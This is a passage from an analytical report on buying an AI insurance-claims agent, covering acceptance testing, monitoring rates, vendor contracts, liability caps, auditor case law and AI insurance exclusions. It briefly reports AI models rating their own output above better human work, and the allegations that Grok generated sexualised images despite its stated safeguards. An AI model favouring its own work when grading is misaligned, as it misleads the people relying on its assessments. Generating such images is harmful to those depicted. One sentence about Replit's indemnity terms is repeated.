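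Epoch used few tasks, and its own staff wrote and graded them, so chance and the staff's preferences may account for some of the 17-point gap. Other evaluations rank models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but reports that it is bad at software engineering. A benchmark index can also hide differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 against 164 for Fable 5.1, but a software score of 164 against 167. None of these evaluations includes a property claim, so an insurer can't use them to learn which model handles claims better.

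Buyers don't need a research group to set up a test of this kind. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends choosing tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test from time to time. For British public contracts, Mondaq's *Procuring trust* advises buyers to define how they will test accuracy in their own use of the product, and to agree on what the supplier will measure and report.

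The insurer also has to choose a standard that reflects what it is paying for. The Remote Labor Index, a test built on real freelance projects, counts an AI's work as a success if a paying client would accept it as at least as good as a professional's. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model, Fable 5, met that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best AI agent when the test began. Newer models probably do better. For the claims agent, the equivalent standard is whether an experienced adjuster would sign the draft without changing it.

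The answer to that question also determines whether the agent saves time. Suppose an adjuster takes 20 minutes to decide a claim alone, 5 minutes to check a draft and another 20 to redo a bad one. If one draft in five is bad, the average claim takes 9 minutes. If every draft is mostly right but has a fault that forces the adjuster to start again, the average is 25 minutes, which is longer than deciding the claim without the agent. A vendor could truthfully advertise a high score in either case.

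Consistency is also worth testing. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes a private benchmark in which agents attempt each task five times. A task counts as solved only if all five runs leave the company's systems in the right state. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each run would pass all five only 59% of the time. Toloka sells testing, but the insurer can run the same kind of test itself with 50 old claims and a dummy payments system.

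If the insurer is choosing between two vendors, it should test both agents on the same claims. On 300 claims, Vendor A's agent might make 15 mistakes and Vendor B's 30. If both get the same 6 claims wrong, there are 9 that only A's agent gets wrong and 24 that only B's does. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, so this is fairly strong evidence that A's agent is better. People should grade the results, or at least a model that neither agent uses, because the models in Epoch's November study ranked their own output above better human work.

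Old claims can't include types of fraud that haven't been invented yet. The insurer can therefore run the agent alongside its adjusters for a few weeks before letting it pay anyone. The agent drafts decisions on live claims, and the adjusters make the real ones. This costs more than a test on old claims because the insurer pays for the work twice, but policyholders bear none of the risk.

### Watching the agent after purchase

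An acceptance test shows how the agent performs on the day of the test, but the insurer must keep checking because the vendor can change the model, the claims can change, and staff can get used to approving whatever the agent drafts.

The simplest method is to pick some of the agent's decisions at random every week and have adjusters decide the same claims without seeing the draft. The sample should include the small claims that the agent paid by itself. The insurer also needs a rule for when to investigate, or it will explain away each bad week as chance. The table assumes that the agent normally gets 2% of claims wrong and that an update raises this to 6%. If the agent handles a million claims a year, its mistakes would rise from about 400 a week to more than 1,100.

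| Claims rechecked each week | Investigate if | False alarms | Chance of noticing the rise in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 or more are wrong | About one a year | 35% |
| 200 | 9 or more are wrong | About one a year | 85% |

Rechecking 200 claims might keep two adjusters busy for most of the week. An insurer that can't spare that much staff time could recheck 50 in an ordinary week and 200 in the two weeks after the model changes, when the risk is highest. This works only if the contract requires the vendor to announce changes.

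Other signs take less work to collect but are harder to interpret. If adjusters overrule fewer drafts than before, the agent may have improved or the adjusters may have stopped reading. The insurer can find out which by slipping a few drafts with known mistakes into the queue each month. The number of refusals the insurer reverses after a complaint is also useful, but it arrives months late and leaves out policyholders who gave up.

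The insurer should also monitor products that it didn't buy as AI. Given techUK's finding about AI features that vendors switch on in existing products, it could require every software supplier to get the insurer's permission before enabling AI on the insurer's data. Small buyers appear to be weakest at monitoring. *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*, from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, found that the smallest firms lagged behind others in tracking problems over time and were more likely to be unfamiliar with how to govern AI purchases.

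### What small buyers can share

An insurer with one person checking vendors can't do all this for every product, but much of the work is the same for every customer. Shared questionnaires are the easiest way to avoid repeating it. A vendor answers one standard set of questions and gives the answers to everyone who asks. *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* describes two options for finance firms. One is a workbook from the industry group Shared Assessments, whose 2026 edition maps its questions to ISO/IEC 42001. The other is a three-tier vendor evaluation published by FS-ISAC, an organization through which financial firms share information about security threats.

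The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme is a useful example because it covers both the vendor's side and the buyer's. The insurer can look up the vendor's answers to the Alliance's questionnaire in the public registry. An unsound vendor can tick "yes" as easily as a sound one, so the answers alone belong near the first row of the table of passes.

The insurer can make the vendor's answers more useful by asking for proof of a few. If 32 of the 320 answers are untrue and the insurer picks 20 at random, it has about an 89% chance of picking at least one untrue answer. The vendor might still explain that answer away, but if it can't produce a change record or a test report for something it said in writing, the insurer has learned a good deal. Ten insurers that shared their results would need to pick only two answers each for about the same chance.

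The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for AI customers also recommend that the contract state which audits the vendor must undergo and who is liable for what. The buyer should have a written procedure for requesting evidence from each kind of supplier in the chain, including the model's developer, and someone should read that evidence. For agents, vendors should supply clear documentation of what the agent can do by itself and which controls limit it.

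Under the guidelines, the vendor should also show evidence that it has fixed any fault found, and if a fix has to wait, the buyer should record who accepted the risk. The people who run the AI system shouldn't control its assessment. In a small insurer, for example, someone from finance could choose which claims to recheck, rather than the claims manager who bought the agent.

The scheme's full set of checks would overwhelm a company with only one person to do them, and some need skills that most small buyers lack, such as attacking an AI system to test its defences. The scheme includes measuring the quality of the agent's output but sets no standard for how good it should be. A small insurer would probably get most of the benefit from the contract terms, the evidence requests and the record of accepted risks, and could leave the rest until it has more staff.

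Pooled assessments go further than questionnaires because the buyers jointly hire someone to examine the supplier. European rules on financial firms' technology suppliers already allow banks and insurers to audit a supplier together. Insurers buying the claims agent could pool test cases as well as money. Twenty insurers that each contributed 100 old subsidence claims would have 2,000, far more than any of them is likely to collect alone. Each insurer would still have to test the agent on its own policy wordings, and because the insurers compete, they would need legal advice on what they may share.

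Black Book Research's *"Governed AI" Emerges as the Deciding Factor in 2026 NHS Procurement* reports a poll of digital leaders in Britain's National Health Service, who described approvals and evaluation as the bottleneck and wanted safety evidence they could reuse. A hospital can reuse another hospital's evidence about how a product stores records or how well it reads a standard scan, but it needs its own evidence about whether its night staff notice the product's warnings.

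Governments have more bargaining power than any small insurer. If a public purchaser requires vendors to test for bias on the relevant population and to keep testing after launch, as Mondaq recommends, vendors have to do that testing anyway and can offer the results to other customers cheaply. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, techUK leads the industry group in the British government's AI assurance consortium, which is meant to connect assurance companies with buyers.

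Procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells doubts that buyers can steer the industry this way. He argues in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* that public buyers still depend on AI vendors for many of the standards and metrics in their contracts, so the industry largely sets the benchmark for its own products, even when a third party does the audit. The objection applies to private schemes too, since technology companies help to write many of the shared questionnaires. It is weaker against a test that the insurer builds from its own claims, with its own adjusters deciding which answers are right.

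## What recourse does a buyer have when the assurance was wrong?

Suppose the insurer buys the claims agent in February 2027, and in May the vendor moves it to a newer model. Two people approve the change, as the SOC 2 report describes, and the next quarterly AIUC-1 tests find nothing serious. But the new model wrongly applies an exclusion for slow leaks to burst pipes, and adjusters sign the drafts. By the time complaints reveal the pattern, the insurer has refused 1,200 valid claims averaging $8,000 each.

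The insurer has to put this right first, because the policyholders' contracts are with the insurer, not the vendor. Blaming the software is unlikely to help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its chatbot invented a refund policy.

The insurer's loss is only what the mistake added to the $9.6 million in claims, which it owed all along. That might be $1.2 million in interest and compensation, $600,000 to re-examine thousands of other refusals, and $1.2 million in legal fees and regulators' penalties, for a total of $3 million. The loss could be much larger in the many American states where courts award extra damages against insurers that unreasonably refuse valid claims.

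### What the vendor promised

The insurer can't recover any of the $3 million under the contract unless the vendor broke a promise in it. The most useful promise would be a warranty, which is a contractual promise that something is true of the product. The insurer has a claim if the vendor warranted that the agent performs as its documentation describes, and the agent missed an accuracy figure given in that documentation.

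Vendors usually promise less. According to the trade publication Reworked, every major enterprise AI provider disclaims any warranty that its output is accurate and excludes liability for "consequential" losses, which follow only indirectly from a breach. The vendor of the claims agent would probably argue that compensation to policyholders is a consequential loss.

The best available comparison of AI contracts with other software contracts comes from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, reports its figures:

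| Contract term | AI vendors | Cloud software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts in the sample, so the wide gaps in the last two rows are more reliable than the narrow ones in the first two. Vendors defend the lack of warranties by arguing that a model's output is partly random, which makes rigid promises hard to keep. That is a fair reason not to promise that every decision will be right, but a vendor can measure a failure rate, so it is a weaker reason not to promise one.

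An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, usually when an outsider sues. A third of the AI vendors offered one against claims that their product infringes someone's intellectual property, but it wouldn't help here because the policyholders aren't complaining about copyright. Some contracts instead require the customer to indemnify the vendor. For example, Replit's terms, analysed in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), require users to cover losses that their use causes the company.

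For example, users of the AI coding tool Replit must cover losses that their use causes the company, under the terms that *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) analyses.

Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on 16,140 signed agreements, some of them only confidentiality agreements. In the year to June 2026, 96% of the cloud-software contracts capped each side's liability at the fees paid. About 7% set a higher cap for particular claims, such as privacy breaches, and 10% had no cap for some claims, mostly extreme cases such as fraud and gross negligence. The companies in the report all started from Common Paper's template, so the wider market is probably less uniform.

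Common Paper also found vendors adding terms that make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output. The insurer's adjusters signed the refusals, so the vendor would cite such a term.

Other contract terms affect whether the insurer can prove its case and limit the damage. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists audit rights, model updates and support after termination among the priorities for a contract. An audit right would let the insurer check the logs to see why the agent refused the claims. Advance notice of the May change would have let it rerun old burst-pipe claims before relying on the changed agent. A right to leave would let it stop paying for the agent and take its records elsewhere.

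Neither Mack nor Common Paper counts how often contracts include these three terms. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) found that AI-specific terms of any kind were rare in more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023. Consumer terms are worse, since all six generative AI services in *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) reserved the right to change the service without notice. Leaving can also be difficult because 87% of Common Paper's cloud contracts renew automatically. An insurer that is still investigating in the last month of its contract may be committed to another term.

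### A cap at every link

Suppose the insurer pays the vendor $250,000 a year, and the contract caps liability at that amount. Even if the insurer proves a breach, it recovers a twelfth of its $3 million loss.

The vendor has 20 such customers, and the new model misreads the exclusion for all of them. Their losses come to $60 million, of which the vendor owes at most $5 million. The vendor pays the host $1 million a year, and the host's liability has the same kind of cap. The model's developer has no contract with the vendor or the insurers. The table shows who bears the $60 million if every company pays up to its cap, and if the vendor has only $1 million of its own to pay with.

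| Who bears the loss | Everyone pays up to the cap | Vendor has only $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 insurers | $55 million | $58 million |
| Vendor | $4 million | $1 million |
| Host | $1 million | $1 million |
| Model developer | Nothing | Nothing |

This is generous to the insurers, because the host pays only if it broke its own promise, and it probably never promised that the model would read exclusions correctly. Negotiating a higher cap helps only if the vendor can pay. With a cap of five times the fees, the vendor would owe $25 million, five times its yearly revenue. The law firm Honigman asks what a vendor's indemnity is worth without adequate insurance, and one from a company with thirty employees may be worth very little. Only 13% of Common Paper's cloud contracts require the vendor to carry any insurance, and about 7% require cover for professional errors.

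### Suing an assessor that someone else hired

Some assessors have much more money than the vendor, but in this example their reports were accurate. The SOC 2 auditor never gave an opinion on how the agent reads exclusions, so the insurer has no false statement to sue over.

Suppose instead that the vendor had stopped rerunning 300 sample claims before every change of model, but the auditor carelessly reported that it still did. Suppose also that a rerun would have caught the fault. The insurer still has no contract with the auditor, so it would have to show that the auditor owed it a duty of care, and courts have kept that duty narrow.

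The leading American case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. Auditors had certified the accounts of a rubber importer and supplied 32 copies, knowing the company would show them to lenders. One lender relied on them and lost its money when the importer collapsed. The court held that the auditors were not liable to the lender for carelessness, though they could be liable for fraud. Judge Cardozo feared that a careless mistake could otherwise expose auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

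New York relaxed the rule slightly in 1985. An outsider can now sue if the accountants knew that the outsider would rely on the report for a particular purpose and did something that linked them to the outsider. Many other states extend the duty to a limited group that the accountants know will receive the report.

English law reached a similar position in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in a company and later took it over, relying on audited accounts that allegedly showed a profit when the company had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, because a statutory audit is meant to help shareholders as a body supervise the company, not to guide investors. An adviser generally owes a duty only if it knows that its statement will reach a particular person or group in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that they are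 likely to rely on it.

The restricted-use wording in a SOC 2 report can therefore help or hurt the insurer. It names customers and prospective customers as intended readers, which is some evidence that the auditor expected them to rely on the report. The readers of a public certificate are closer to Cardozo's indeterminate class, because anyone can read it. But an assessor can use the restricted-use wording to deny responsibility. In 2015 an English court rejected a claim by Barclays against the accounting firm Grant Thornton without a full trial, because the audit reports expressly disclaimed responsibility to anyone but the client. All these cases concern financial accounts, and it is uncertain how a court would treat a report on an AI vendor's controls.

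Lawyers at Jackson Lewis, commenting on Inc.'s reporting on Delve, repeated a warning that organisations that rely on flawed reports may end up liable for them. An insurer that wants better protection can ask the assessor for a letter accepting that the insurer will rely on the report. If a group of insurers hires the assessor directly, it can sue under that contract, though the assessor will probably want to cap its liability there too.

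### Oregon and Virginia sue over Grok

A developer's published safety claims can lead to a lawsuit even when no contract mentions them. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced separate, coordinated suits against SpaceX, its social network X and the former xAI companies behind the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies told consumers Grok was safe while it produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026) reports that they were the first states to sue over this.

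*Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) explains that the states' legal theory is deception. Virginia alleges, in a single count under its Consumer Protection Act, that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and concealed what they knew about Grok. Oregon makes two similar allegations under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act. Its third allegation, which doesn't depend on anything the companies said, is that design choices such as failing to build safeguards were unconscionable.

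Oregon can seek up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, and Virginia is asking for up to $2,500. Both also want court orders to stop the conduct and to make the companies give up money they gained from it. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. In Oregon, the maximum for one misleading sentence would be $25,000 if the court treated it as a single violation, or $250 million if the court counted it once for each of 10,000 users.

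The suits are at the earliest stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The companies may try to move the cases to federal court. X's safety team said that people who made such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked to get around its safeguards.

The most important detail for buyers is that Oregon's evidence includes the model card for Grok 4, which described safeguards meant to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material. If the states win, developers will have a stronger reason to check such statements before publishing them, but also a reason to publish fewer, which would leave buyers with less information. Publishing less would only partly protect developers, because both states also object to what the companies left out, and several laws now require large developers to publish safety information.

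The insurer probably couldn't bring a similar case, because both statutes mainly protect people who buy for personal or household use. It can instead copy the safety statements it relies on into its contract and have the vendor warrant them.

### What insurance covers

The vendor's insurer might pay what the vendor can't. It is called the underwriter here to avoid confusion with the insurer that bought the agent.

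Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Underwriters had neither priced nor measured that risk.

Insurers are now excluding AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard American policy forms and is unrelated to the standards body ISO, released three optional exclusions for general liability policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. American courts often read that phrase as requiring only a loose causal connection, so an insurer might refuse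 a claim in which AI played a small part. The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use these forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. That figure counts filing records, not policies, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

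These exclusions would make little difference to the burst-pipe claims. A wrongly refused claim is a purely financial loss, which general liability policies don't normally cover. The exclusions would matter if the agent told a policyholder that it was safe to switch on the power in a flooded house. For the refusals, the vendor needs professional liability (errors and omissions) cover, and the insurer should check that policy for AI exclusions too.

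A few underwriters sell policies written for AI. Trout and colleagues describe separate policies with limits of up to $50 million that cover invented facts, data leaks, intellectual property claims and damage to reputation. Other underwriters add AI cover to an existing policy, often with a lower limit. Trout and colleagues call these products expensive and often narrow. They also recommend that underwriters exclude losses caused by failures of the upstream model, because three developers supply more than 80% of the enterprise market and one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. If the vendor's policy left out such losses, it might not pay for the misread exclusion at all. The vendor and the underwriter could then argue over whether the model or the vendor's instructions caused the mistake, and neither could prove its case without good logs.

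### Do underwriters have a reason to test well?

Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters use certificates to decide whether to offer cover and at what price, since applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. They also want underwriters to look beyond the certificate, because a certified agent that trades shares is far riskier than one that summarises documents. An underwriter should set the premium according to whether the agent acts or only recommends, how often people overrule it, and how it performs in realistic tests.

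The argument for trusting an underwriter's judgement is that the underwriter loses money when it is wrong, while an auditor that misses a fault usually keeps its fee. The underwriter therefore has a financial reason to look for faults. If it could lose $5 million on a vendor's policy, a $50,000 test pays for itself by cutting the chance of a full loss by one percentage point.

The argument is weaker when policy limits are low. If the policy pays at most $250,000, the same test has to cut the chance of a full loss by at least 20 percentage points to be worth its cost. An underwriter that excludes upstream failures also has little reason to examine the model.

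Another problem is that insurers have little loss data. Suppose an underwriter covers 100 vendors for a year and none has a serious loss. The true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would make the expected cost of a $5 million policy $150,000 a year, or it could be close to zero. The year's results are even weaker evidence if the vendors share a model, and a new model can make them obsolete. Trout and colleagues reply that test results can substitute for the missing loss records. That may work, but it could take years to find out whether the tests predicted real losses, and meanwhile a competitor that skips them can charge less.

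That report's lead author, Trout, works for AIUC and so has an interest in the argument. His earlier paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), is more cautious. It acknowledges that insurance can make customers less careful, and that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win business and encouraging box-ticking. It concludes that insurers can do most to reduce harm from catastrophes that injure outsiders, and much less for small risks and accidents that harm a product's own customers, where the market already gives companies some reason to take care. A claims agent that misreads an exclusion is closer to the second kind.
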